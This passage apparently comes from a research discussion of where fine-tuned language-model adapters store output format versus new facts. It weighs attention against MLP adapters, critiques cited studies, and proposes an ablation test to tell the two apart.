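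Format therefore seems easy to write in either attention or MLP layers, while facts seem easier to write in MLP layers. This difference can help a developer limit what an adapter learns, but it does not separate format from facts, because an MLP adapter may use the same weights for both.

Developers can still impose a division, as Fleshman and Van Durme did by using attention adapters for tasks and MLP adapters for knowledge. They cite the key-value account as their reason for using MLP adapters for knowledge. Their good results show this arrangement works, but they did not try the reverse or put both kinds of adapter on the same layers. They also trained the two kinds on different data, which could account for much of the difference in what each learned.

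Kaplan and colleagues describe learning the task and learning new facts as separable. Their results justify this in a limited sense, since one model learned the task but almost none of the facts. To show that the two are stored in separate weights, researchers would need to train an adapter on all the layers at once and then remove parts of it. If removing the MLP part erased the new facts but left the format intact, and removing the attention part did the opposite, that would be good evidence that they are stored separately. Freezing layers before training cannot show this, because the remaining weights might learn things they would not have learned if the whole network had been free to change.
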